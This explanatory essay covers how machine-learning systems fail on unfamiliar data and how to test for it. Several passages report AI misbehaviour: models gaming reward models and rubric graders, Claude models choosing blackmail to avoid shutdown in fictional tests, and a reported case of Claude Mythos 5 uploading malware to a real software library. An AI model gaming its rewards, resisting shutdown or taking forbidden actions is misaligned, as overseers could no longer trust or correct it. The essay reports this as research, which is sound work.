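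In one run, training had raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The gold rating of the writer that learned from this judge rose to 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, and then fell to 501. A writer that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542 at the same point. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not have caused the drop, and a follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

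All three experiments use another model's evaluation to define true quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this by training a model on legal questions that have right answers. The model's accuracy on 320 questions it had not trained on fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Meanwhile, its proxy reward rose, and its answers grew by an average of 86 words and became full of citations and legal jargon.

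### Mark schemes as targets

Reward models are hard to interpret, so a target people can read might work better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a target similar to an exam mark scheme. Each medical or science question had a written list of weighted criteria. An AI grader marked each criterion as met or not, and the model was trained to raise its total score.

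To check the grader, the researchers had three stronger AI judges review the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. They counted a credit as undeserved when all three judges agreed that the model hadn't met the criterion. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of undeserved credits rose from 39% to 65% during training. A typical mistake was giving full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model improved for 200 training steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

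With a stronger grader, the undeserved share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. But while judges who used the mark scheme preferred the trained model's answers, judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The written criteria made the grader's mistakes easy to locate and classify, but they had gaps that a better grader could not fill.

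Over-optimisation is common in these experiments, but it isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. Choosing by this proxy does no harm, because it still ranks every answer correctly. The harm depends on whether a proxy's errors favour the kinds of answer that the search turns up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, decline in a similar way, and that retraining on fresh feedback slows the decline with diminishing returns.

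### Cues that work only in the training data

Some of these errors come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not where people will use the model. Doctors sometimes mark the skin in ink around a lesion they believe is cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on this ink.

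Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions in the training photographs have ink around them. A model that looks only for ink will be right 90% of the time on those photographs. If a clinic then uses it on photographs taken before a doctor has seen the patient and marked the skin, the model will miss every cancer. More training on the same photographs won't help. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't otherwise in the picture, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible score.

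D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on a different shortcut, the stereotype that certain jobs belong to men or women. They trained five copies of the language model BERT and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The copies differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set the starting point and other chance elements of training. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. They then tried sentences whose wording made clear whom the pronoun referred to, and changed the pronoun's gender. This change should not have affected a model without the shortcut. The copies varied considerably in how much they relied on the stereotype, despite their similar test scores.

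Models that do better on familiar cases usually do better on unfamiliar ones too, which supports choosing models by test score. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that accuracy on familiar and shifted data can become negatively correlated when the training data contains wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Shortcuts can create the same conditions.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. The language model being trained on its scores kept apologising until the training collapsed.

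### Models that tie on the test

The pronoun experiment also illustrates underspecification, in which many models perform equally well on the training data and the test but behave differently on other inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the related point that many models can do well on a familiar test even when only some solve the problem as intended.

In a standard model of epidemics, two different sets of parameters can fit the early case counts equally well. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.30 and D is 5, the growth rate is 0.30 − 0.20, or 0.10 a day. If β is 0.15 and D is 20, it is 0.15 − 0.05, which is also 0.10. Yet about 6% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 30% at the peak of the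 second. A program that fits the early data will return one pair or the other depending on where its search starts.

To see whether this happens in large models, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% | 0.11 points |
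| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The drop in average accuracy is ordinary brittleness, which every copy shares. Underspecification appears in the last column, where the spread between copies is more than twenty times as large on the pixelated photographs as on the standard test. The standard scores did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated photographs. If a developer had trained one copy and run only the standard test, chance would have decided how well it handled pixelated photographs, and the developer would not have known.

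*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same pattern in 25 reward models, which had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data. The disagreement grew as a language model was tuned to one of them, because the tuning partly fitted that reward model's peculiarities. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared sets of 100 models and found that even those with almost identical accuracy could differ significantly in their internal workings and behaviour.

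Scale may reduce some of the variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models drifted apart during training and later grew more alike, while smaller ones never grew more alike again. Agreement was slower and less reliable on rare words than on common ones, so copies may still differ most where data is sparse. A large set of tied models can also be a good sign. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, cites research linking such sets to the existence of a simple model that is just as accurate.

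### Growing confidence far from the data

A wrong answer does less damage if the system reports low confidence in it. Many neural networks are made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks can become more confident as inputs become less like the training data.

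Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger factors moves it outwards in a straight line. A straight line never re-enters a region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually stays in one. There, each class's score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows, so the class whose score rises fastest ends up with the highest score, by a margin that grows without limit.

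The network turns scores into confidence with the softmax formula. For two classes, if one score leads the other by g, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−g). A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%, whether or not the input makes sense. The same problem can occur in a simple points-based scorecard that converts its total into a probability. If it adds points for each year without a claim and has no upper limit, a customer whose form mistakenly gives 900 years will be rated exceptionally safe.

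Hein and colleagues checked the result by scaling up images of random noise. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, multiplying the noise by 1.5 was typically enough to produce 99.9% confidence. For one that read house numbers, the factor was 28.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, so it doesn't apply to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Networks could still assign high confidence to noise within the permitted range, but their confidence often fell on real pictures of unfamiliar things. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object averaged 95% confidence on its own test pictures and 80% on house numbers, which was still much too high. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs moved away from the training data, predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing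 the input.

Designers can also choose networks to which the proof doesn't apply. In radial basis function networks, which compare each input with stored examples, confidence becomes almost even across the classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class eventually dominates the original ones as inputs move away from the data. Ziomek and Whittle (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that a single layer that rescales the signals inside a network keeps its outputs bounded. They proved this for infinitely wide networks and found the same stability in experiments on ordinary ones. Bounded outputs can still be confident, because with two classes, a lead of only 5 for one output over the other gives 99.3% confidence.

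These repairs deal with inputs that are numerically far from the training data. A new kind of claim or skin lesion may have ordinary values in every field, in which case we can't use arguments about distant inputs to predict how confident the network will be.

### Why a larger test of the same kind doesn't help

The usual safeguard is to hold back some of the data and test the finished system on it. Two models that give the same answers on that data get the same score, even if they differ on other inputs. Adding more cases of the same kind only makes the score more precise. The insurer could check a million more of last year's claims and find that its error rate was 4.0% rather than roughly 4%, without learning anything about a kind of claim that didn't exist last year.

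To find any of these failures, the tester has to include cases that the original data lacks. Held-back photographs from the same hospital have the same ink on them, so a system that uses the ink as a shortcut gets a higher test score. Held-back forms seldom include a customer with 900 years of good behaviour, and held-back answers written before optimisation began don't include the strange ones that optimisation will produce.

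## Whether legible models break more easily: the evidence

The insurer's scorecard does badly on the new kind of claim, but legibility may not be the cause. A neural network trained on the same past claims would also have had no examples of the new kind, and it might do worse. A fair test would train a legible model and an opaque one on the same data, test both on the same unfamiliar cases, and compare how far their accuracy falls. Researchers have run few such tests, mostly on models with a readable structure, and the results may not apply to language models that learn from written rules.

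### Additive models

A generalised additive model predicts a number by adding up curves, one for each input:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve fitted to the data. A person can plot each curve and read off how much its input adds to the total. The insurer's scorecard is a crude version of this model, with steps instead of curves.

In an invented example, an additive model predicts a flat's monthly rent from its size and its distance from the city centre. It starts at £500, adds £900 for a large flat, and adds £600 for a central one. The training data includes large suburban flats and small central flats, but no large central flats. The model can still predict £2,000 for a large central flat, because it estimates the effects of size and distance separately and the data covers both large flats and central ones. A model that sorts flats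 into groups has no group for this flat, so it may put it with the large suburban ones and predict £1,400.

This works well only if the two effects are additive. If each extra square metre costs more in the centre, the true rent may be £2,600, and the predicted £2,000 is too low. Many additive models therefore include pairwise terms, which are surfaces that depend on two inputs. But estimating the extra cost with a surface for size and distance would require rents for large central flats, which the data lacks. Pairwise terms also make a model harder to read. With ten inputs there are ten curves and 45 possible surfaces, and with 30 inputs there are 435 possible surfaces.

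*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with pairwise terms to LightGBM, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The sum of so many trees is hard to follow, even though a single small tree is easy to follow. On ordinary test data the additive model was competitive, ranking 11th among about 30 models across 100 regression datasets, in which the task is to predict a number.

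To create unfamiliar cases, Dimitriadis and colleagues searched each dataset for a region to cut out of the middle. They trained a simple model, usually one that looked up a case's nearest neighbours, on everything outside a candidate region and measured how well it predicted the cases inside. They then adjusted the region to make the predictions worse, and repeated the process for up to 300 rounds. Finally, they trained the additive model and LightGBM on the data outside the hardest regions and tested them on the data inside.

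The comparison used R² to score predictions. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always giving the average answer, and a negative score is worse. The additive model's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. If neither model had an advantage and the datasets were independent, a result at least this lopsided in the additive model's favour would occur about twice in a thousand comparisons. On average, the additive model's drop was smaller by 0.247, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488.

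| Dataset | Additive model, familiar | Additive model, cut region | LightGBM, familiar | LightGBM, cut region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Computer activity (cpu-act), excluded | 0.99 | −111 | 0.98 | −5.7 |

The mean is higher than the typical advantage because two datasets, on laptop prices and Treasury data, account for about three fifths of the total difference. Without them the mean falls to 0.10, and the median over all 22 datasets is 0.12.

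The excluded datasets matter more. The researchers cut regions from 40 datasets but left out 18, including those on which both models scored below zero in the cut region, because they reasoned that neither model had learned anything useful there. But on two datasets about computer activity, the additive model scored about −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored about −5.7 and −5.5. Restoring only these two would change the average difference from 0.25 in favour of the additive model to more than 13 in favour of LightGBM.

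Two cases can change the average so much that it isn't a good summary, and including them would still leave 18 wins out of 24. But the size of those two failures matters to anyone who relies on the predictions. An R² of −111 means that the squared errors were 112 times as large as those from always predicting the average. A difference in structure may explain these failures. Each of LightGBM's trees can return only values it learned in training, so their total stays within a fixed range, whereas a curve or surface can move far outside that range across a stretch with no data. Dimitriadis and colleagues saw some of their fitted curves and surfaces bend sharply in such stretches.

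The comparison also covers only numerical inputs, numerical answers and one competing model. All the holes were inside the range of the data, so it doesn't test inputs outside that range. It tests only covariate shift, because the relationship between inputs and answers never changed, so a model that had learned a shortcut would not necessarily have done worse. The researchers attribute the advantage to smooth curves that each depend on one or two inputs, so an opaque model that also tends to fit smooth functions might share it.

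They also did not measure whether either model gave any warning. A reader of an additive model can plot the number of training cases under each curve and see where there are too few. In the rent example, neither plot would show a problem, because there are plenty of large flats and plenty of central ones. The shortage of flats that are both large and central appears only on a plot of size against distance, and a gap that depends on three inputs may not appear on any plot a person would think to draw.

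Dimitriadis and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether interpretable models generalise differently from black boxes on tabular data. Their result is good evidence that an interpretable structure need not make a model more fragile. The evidence that it makes a model more robust is weaker, because it comes from one comparison and depends on leaving out the additive model's worst failures.

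### Concept models and human corrections

A concept model first scores named features, or concepts, and then makes a prediction from those scores. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it might score features such as a striped wing or a hooked beak, then use the scores to predict the species. (These concepts are unrelated to concept shift.) If the model misses the stripes, a person can see the error in the scores, correct it, and rerun the prediction.

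In the strict version, the model predicts the species from the concept scores alone, which works if the list of concepts covers everything that matters. To relax that requirement, designers have added side channels that carry other details from the photograph straight to the final step. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared several versions on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts, and 50 kinds of animal, using 85. They then kept only a random quarter of the bird concepts and a tenth of the animal concepts.

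| Accuracy on familiar photographs | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter of concepts | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict concept model | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept model with a side channel | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary neural network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The strict model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network when it had a full list of concepts, but fell 13 to 15 points behind with a short list. Adding the side channel recovered the whole loss, so a developer who looked only at this table would choose the model with the side channel.

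Problems arise when a person tries to help the model with a photograph unlike its training data. In an invented example, a model adds up points for "zebra" and chooses zebra if the total is positive. The concept "striped" adds 3 points if present and subtracts 3 if absent. On familiar photographs, the side channel adds or subtracts at most 1 point, so the concept always determines the answer.

Now both models receive a photograph covered in specks and fail to detect the stripes. The strict model's total is −3. An expert who can still see the stripes corrects the concept, which raises the total to 3, and the model answers zebra. In the other model, the specks have also pushed the side channel to −5, a value it never took in training. The total starts at −8 and the same correction raises it only to −2, so the answer is still wrong. The remaining error comes from the side channel, whose values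 are unnamed and not displayed to the expert.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In the real models, each concept has two long lists of numbers, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. A correction selects the right list, but the model has computed both from the damaged photograph. In the strict version, a correction replaces the score with a fixed value, so each concept the expert corrects makes the input to the final step more like the input from a clean photograph.

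The experiments matched this account. The researchers added black and white specks to up to a tenth of each photograph's colour values, then corrected the concepts step by step. The strict models' accuracy on damaged photographs converged with their accuracy on clean ones, but the side-channel model's accuracy on damaged photographs stayed well below its accuracy on clean ones even after every concept had been corrected.

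Without human corrections, these models were brittle. With a quarter of the bird concepts and specks on only 5% of pixels, the side-channel model's accuracy fell from 74% to 24%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a model that turns its side channel down when it is unsure. If p is the probability that a concept is present, the model keeps the fraction 1 − H(p) of the side channel's contribution, where

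H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The model keeps about 92% of the contribution at p = 0.99, about 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. With corrections on damaged photographs, its accuracy was up to about 48% higher than the earlier side-channel model's. On familiar photographs, it kept most of the accuracy that side channels add.

The repair relies on the model being less certain about strange photographs. These models were less certain on average, but a network can also be very confident about inputs far from its training data, in which case the side channel would stay on. Even with the repair, accuracy on the damaged photographs was only 30% without an expert's corrections, and an expert can't correct a concept in a photograph too damaged to read.

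Named concepts can't be relied on to protect a model by themselves. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions that large pretrained image models made through concepts with predictions made directly from the same internal features. The concept-based predictions were not necessarily more robust to noise. When the content of the pictures changed, for example when a water background was replaced with land, the concept-based predictions lost more accuracy than the direct ones.

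The paper describes three ways this can happen. First, noise may corrupt the concept scores, so that the model no longer detects stripes that are still there. Second, the scores may be right but the final step may fail. For example, a model that has learned to treat water in the background as a sign of a waterbird may misclassify a duck on a lawn. Third, the list may lack a concept that matters in the new setting, in which case no weighting of the listed concepts will work in both the old setting and the new one.

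An expert's corrections help only with spoiled scores. The duck really is on a lawn, so the expert has no score to correct. Because the model's structure is readable, however, someone can look at the weights in the final step, see that "water" counts towards "waterbird", and remove it. The missing concept is the hardest to deal with because it appears in neither the scores nor the weights.

Choi and colleagues instead adapt the model automatically, using new pictures without checked answers. Their method realigns the concept scores with the old ones, adjusts the final step, and adds new concepts. It raised accuracy after a shift by up to 28%, roughly to the level of the direct predictions. Because it has no checked answers to learn from, it can't handle concept shift. Nobody chose the added concepts in advance, so someone also has to work out what they mean before the model is as readable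 as it was.

In these experiments, the strict concept model's list of concepts was incomplete, which already reduced its accuracy on familiar photographs. Relaxing the structure stopped this from lowering the test score but created another weakness, which appeared only when the photographs changed and a person intervened.

### Written rules for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they describe good behaviour: they can write firm rules, or describe aims and values and leave the model to apply them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, explains the company's choice. It grants that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't require trust in the good sense of whoever follows them, and make the model harder to manipulate. But it objects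 that rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and that following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. It says judgement can adapt to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate.

They also argue that unexplained rules generalise badly. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't help the person. The model might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs, and apply this to conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. On this view, a rule can do damage outside its own scope, whereas a bad line in a scorecard affects only the claims that trigger it.

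Askell and colleagues still keep a small number of absolute prohibitions. They think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very severe, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. An absolute rule discourages manipulation because it leaves no exceptions to argue for. This matters even when arguments rarely succeed. If people can talk a model out of a refusal once in 100 attempts, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

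The same calculation applies to a model that breaks its firm rule once in 100 attempts. A scorecard's decisions follow its published rules exactly. If the insurer trained a language model on the scorecard instead, customers could still read the rules, but they could no longer add up their points and be sure of the decision. The trained model might not be legible even though the document it learned from is.

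Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, while working on a task, uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was using a simulated internet. This arguably breached one of the absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution. Somebody caught the malware and took it down within an hour. Even an absolute rule depends on a judgement about the facts, and here that judgement was wrong. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank accepted that a rule's presence in the constitution doesn't guarantee that Claude will always follow it.

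### Training on rules, examples and reasons

Few public experiments test how these kinds of training carry over to new situations. The most direct comparison between examples and reasons is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, measuring the amount in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then counted how often the model acted unethically in fictional scenarios where doing so could help it pursue its assigned goal, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

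| Extra training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row removed only a third of the unethical choices, even though every example ended with the right choice and the scenarios were much like those in the test. Adding reasons removed most of the unethical choices. The last row is the best evidence of generalisation, because in training the model only advised a person facing a dilemma, while in the test it acted alone. The model trained this way also did better than the others on a broader set of behavioural tests.

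Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Its developers had improved its test results more than its behaviour, and had made the remaining problem harder to detect.

These results favour explaining a rule over merely demonstrating it, but they don't show that judgement works better than rules. The best explained examples came from a model instructed to give great weight to established rules and norms and to leave final decisions to people, and nobody trained a comparison model on firm rules without reasons. The reasons may also account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers skipped the final step in preparing the advice data, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution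 better, unethical choices rose from about 1% to 19%. That rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once.

Researchers outside the company got less encouraging results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. A seven-clause charter determines who should get each run, based on factors such as skill and how recently a crew last had work, and it never mentions cost. The researchers trained models first on a large collection of documents about the charter, then on worked examples that used only five of the clauses, and tested them on all seven.

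The models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, with or without the documents. On the other two, the larger model followed the charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a smaller model, the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents contained demonstrations of those two clauses, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced these with plain descriptions. In a second invented setting, a programming language, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as training on the other rules continued.

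In another of their experiments, the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew in the training examples, so either motive could explain the choice. The motive the model learned then depended on the documents. When the charter and the price later conflicted, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that figure fell to 13%.

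When asked about the charter, both models still discussed and endorsed it about equally. One followed it nine times in ten and the other about once in eight, but a reviewer who read the charter and questioned the models about it would not have found this difference. It appeared only in cases where the charter and the price conflicted.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in simple invented settings, and used public methods, while developers may have better ones. Their experiments also differ from Anthropic's in the models, the training data and the kind of new situation, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports negative results. The effects of documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear after the model's later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, training on documents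 about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference compared with training on documents about badly behaved AI.

Another approach is to train a model so that its stated rules and its behaviour match. *Self-CTRL* (2026) did this with 756 examples from eight categories of request and held back two other categories. Consistency improved on those two, and on principles the training had not covered. Such training could make a model's stated rules a better guide to what it will do in new cases. However, a model can be consistent with a bad rule, and the consistency scores are themselves a proxy because they came from a language model's judgements.

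Anthropic's view that unexplained rules generalise worse is plausible, and its own results on reasons fit it. But nobody has yet published a direct test, which would mean training one model on firm rules and another on judgement, then giving both the same unfamiliar cases.

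## Stating where the system should work and testing beyond it

Developers of any kind of system can look for its weak spots before releasing it. They start with the operating domain, a written statement of the conditions under which they intend the system to work and have tested it. They should then deliberately test it outside those conditions.

### Conditions a program can check

Makers of self-driving cars call this statement the operational design domain. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that driving is easier on a freeway or in a traffic jam than on city streets, so a maker who limits a car to freeways has fewer hazards to deal with. Outside the permitted conditions, the car must hand over control or switch to another mode.

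This works only if the car can tell when it has left those conditions, and its driving software may not detect that reliably. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the system classified her at different times as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and it never correctly predicted her path. A rule such as "hand over control if a pedestrian is in the road" would not have helped, because the system never identified her as a pedestrian.

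Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want a guard, a simpler program that engineers can check thoroughly and that can override the complex one. A single guard for every kind of road would be crude and might brake hard too often, so they propose dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In traffic, a forward-looking radar and emergency braking might be enough, while on a highway the guard could use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the speed. Another program would detect which micro-ODD the car was in and select the guard. This is much easier than driving, so it might not require machine learning. They give no test results for this proposal. Designers can also choose a domain that is easy to guard, such as a closed track used only by a shuttle bus.

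The insurer has an easier job because its inputs are already fields on a form. It could write these five conditions:

| Type of condition | What the program checks | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The amount claimed is between £20 and £2,000, and the years without a claim are between 0 and 60 | A customer with 900 years of good behaviour |
| Category | The item and the cause of damage each appeared in at least 500 of last year's claims | A claim for a type of gadget that is new to the market |
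| Combination | That item and that cause appeared together at least 100 times last year | A bicycle damaged by a power surge |
| Records | The form is the version used in testing, and the price list is less than 30 days old | A claim on a redesigned form |
| Rate of arrival | No more than 500 claims a day need a handler | A storm that closes the repair shops |

The third condition catches claims in which each field looks ordinary but the combination is unusual, as with the large central flat in the rent example. The fifth differs from the others because no single claim can break it. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars had a sound rule for each dark traffic signal, but no limit on how many cars could need help at once. The counting period depends on how long a case can wait. The insurer can count by the day because a claim can wait until the afternoon, but a company with cars stopped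 in traffic would have to count by the minute.

Each new condition also takes handlers' time. Suppose the first four conditions catch every claim of the new kind, which makes 100 a day. One in five of the other 1,900 claims is doubtful, which adds 380, so the handlers now receive 480 claims on an average day instead of 400. The standard deviation is √(1,900 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 17, so referrals will exceed 500 on about one day in eight. Before the change, that happened less than once in a million days. The insurer has to loosen a condition, hire someone, or accept a queue.

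Some assumptions can't go in the table because no program can check them from the form. The insurer assumes that customers choose the right heading, that they tell the truth, and that a claim that deserved payment last year would deserve it now. If customers enter the new kind of claim under an old heading, it will pass the first four conditions. The insurer should record these assumptions beside the others so its investigators know what to look for.

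### Holding out a period, a place or a group

A random sample of last year's claims would cover the same months, regions and headings that the scorecard's designers had already used. For a harder test, they could leave out a whole period, region or heading when fitting the scorecard, then test it on the claims they left out. For example, they could fit it to claims from January to September and test it on claims from October to December. Leaving out a heading comes closest to simulating a new kind of claim, because the scorecard would have no line for it.

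*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out a strict version for image classifiers. The researchers hold out one source of images and train on the rest, repeating this for every source. They set aside 20% of each training source for choosing between versions of the model, and don't use the held-out source for training, tuning or choosing. The rule against using it for choosing is easy to break. If the insurer tries 20 versions of its scorecard and keeps the one that does best in the held-out region, that region has become a target, and the score there will probably be too good.

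A tester can also use a program to select which data to leave out, as Dimitriadis and colleagues did when they cut the hardest regions from their datasets. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) provides ready-made splits of tabular data into familiar and unfamiliar groups, for tasks such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

### Changes that should make no difference

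Another kind of test alters an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. The insurer could change the customer's name, or list two damaged items in the opposite order, and see whether the decision changes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a decision with a different race or gender and comparing the results. These tests are easy to run because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that it shouldn't change. For the same reason, they can't show that a system is accurate, since a scorecard that refused every claim would pass them all.

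Language models are harder to test because many of them can give different answers to exactly the same input. *Robots in the City* (2026) controls for this. The researchers asked two models to choose between pairs of images that showed a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. When they swapped the left and right images, the models chose the same scene as before in 74% and 75% of trials. When they repeated the trials without swapping the images, the models matched their earlier choice in only 81% and 82% of trials. The swap itself therefore accounts for only about seven percentage points of the inconsistency. Without the plain repeats, a tester would have wrongly concluded that image order changed about a quarter of the choices.

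Models with nearly the same average accuracy can also differ in how much the prompt affects them. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested several models on 2,365 easy science questions in 32 settings, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Two small models of the same size averaged 61.0% and 61.3%. The first model's accuracy varied by 26 points across the settings, mostly because of the number of examples, while the second's varied by 8, mostly because of the wording. A developer who tested both in only one setting could have found either one more accurate.

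### Counterfactual model testing

Testers can simulate a shift they anticipate by taking old cases with checked answers and altering them as the shift would. To simulate the storm, the insurer could remove the repair estimate from half of last year's claims and rerun the scorecard. It already knows the right decisions for those claims, so it can count the new mistakes.

The same change in the data can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Its records might show that people are listening less. If they really are, more of them will cancel. But if a fault stops the service from matching some customers to their listening history, the records will contain zeros for people who listen as much as ever, and cancellations won't rise.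 Leest and colleagues separate changes in the population from changes in how the data pipeline records it, and reproduce both kinds on old cases.

The method needs a reference batch of cases with checked answers, a current batch without them, and records of how the pipeline produced each field, such as whether a lookup succeeded or how old a stored figure was. It then has four steps:

1. Compare the pipeline records for the two batches to find what has changed.
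2. Reproduce each fault on the reference cases. If a field is now missing in 40% of cases, blank it in 40% of the old ones and fill the gap in the same way as the live system.
3. Give each reference case a weight so that the old batch has the same mix as the current one. The weight is the current share of that kind of case divided by its old share, using only fields that the faults have not affected.
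4. Run the model on the altered cases and calculate its weighted error rate.

Leest and colleagues designed this for systems already in use, but a developer can apply it to an imagined shift before release. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of last year's claims were for phones and 20% for bicycles, and that the scorecard was wrong on 3% of phone claims and 8% of bicycle claims. The overall error rate is 4%, as before. The insurer wants to know what would happen if bicycles rose to half of all claims and the purchase price were missing from 40% of forms. To match the new mix of claims, each old phone claim gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each old bicycle claim gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

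| Error rate | Phones | Bicycles | Last year's mix | Imagined mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price field working | 3% | 8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Price missing on 40% of forms | 5% | 16% | 7.2% | 10.5% |

The table also shows how much repairing the price field would help. With the imagined mix, the repair would cut the error rate by 5 points, or 100 wrong decisions a day. With last year's mix, it would cut the rate by only 3.2 points, or 64 wrong decisions a day, so an insurer that ignored the change in its customers would underestimate the benefit.

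To measure how accurate such estimates are, Leest and colleagues put simulated faults into real datasets and compared the estimated performance with the true one. They used 12 TableShift datasets, a music service's cancellations, taxi-style trip times and loan defaults. These are the average errors in estimating a model's accuracy when data went missing, in percentage points:

| Way of estimating current accuracy | TableShift | Cancellations | Loan defaults |
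|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweight using all fields, faulty ones included | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and the change in population | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

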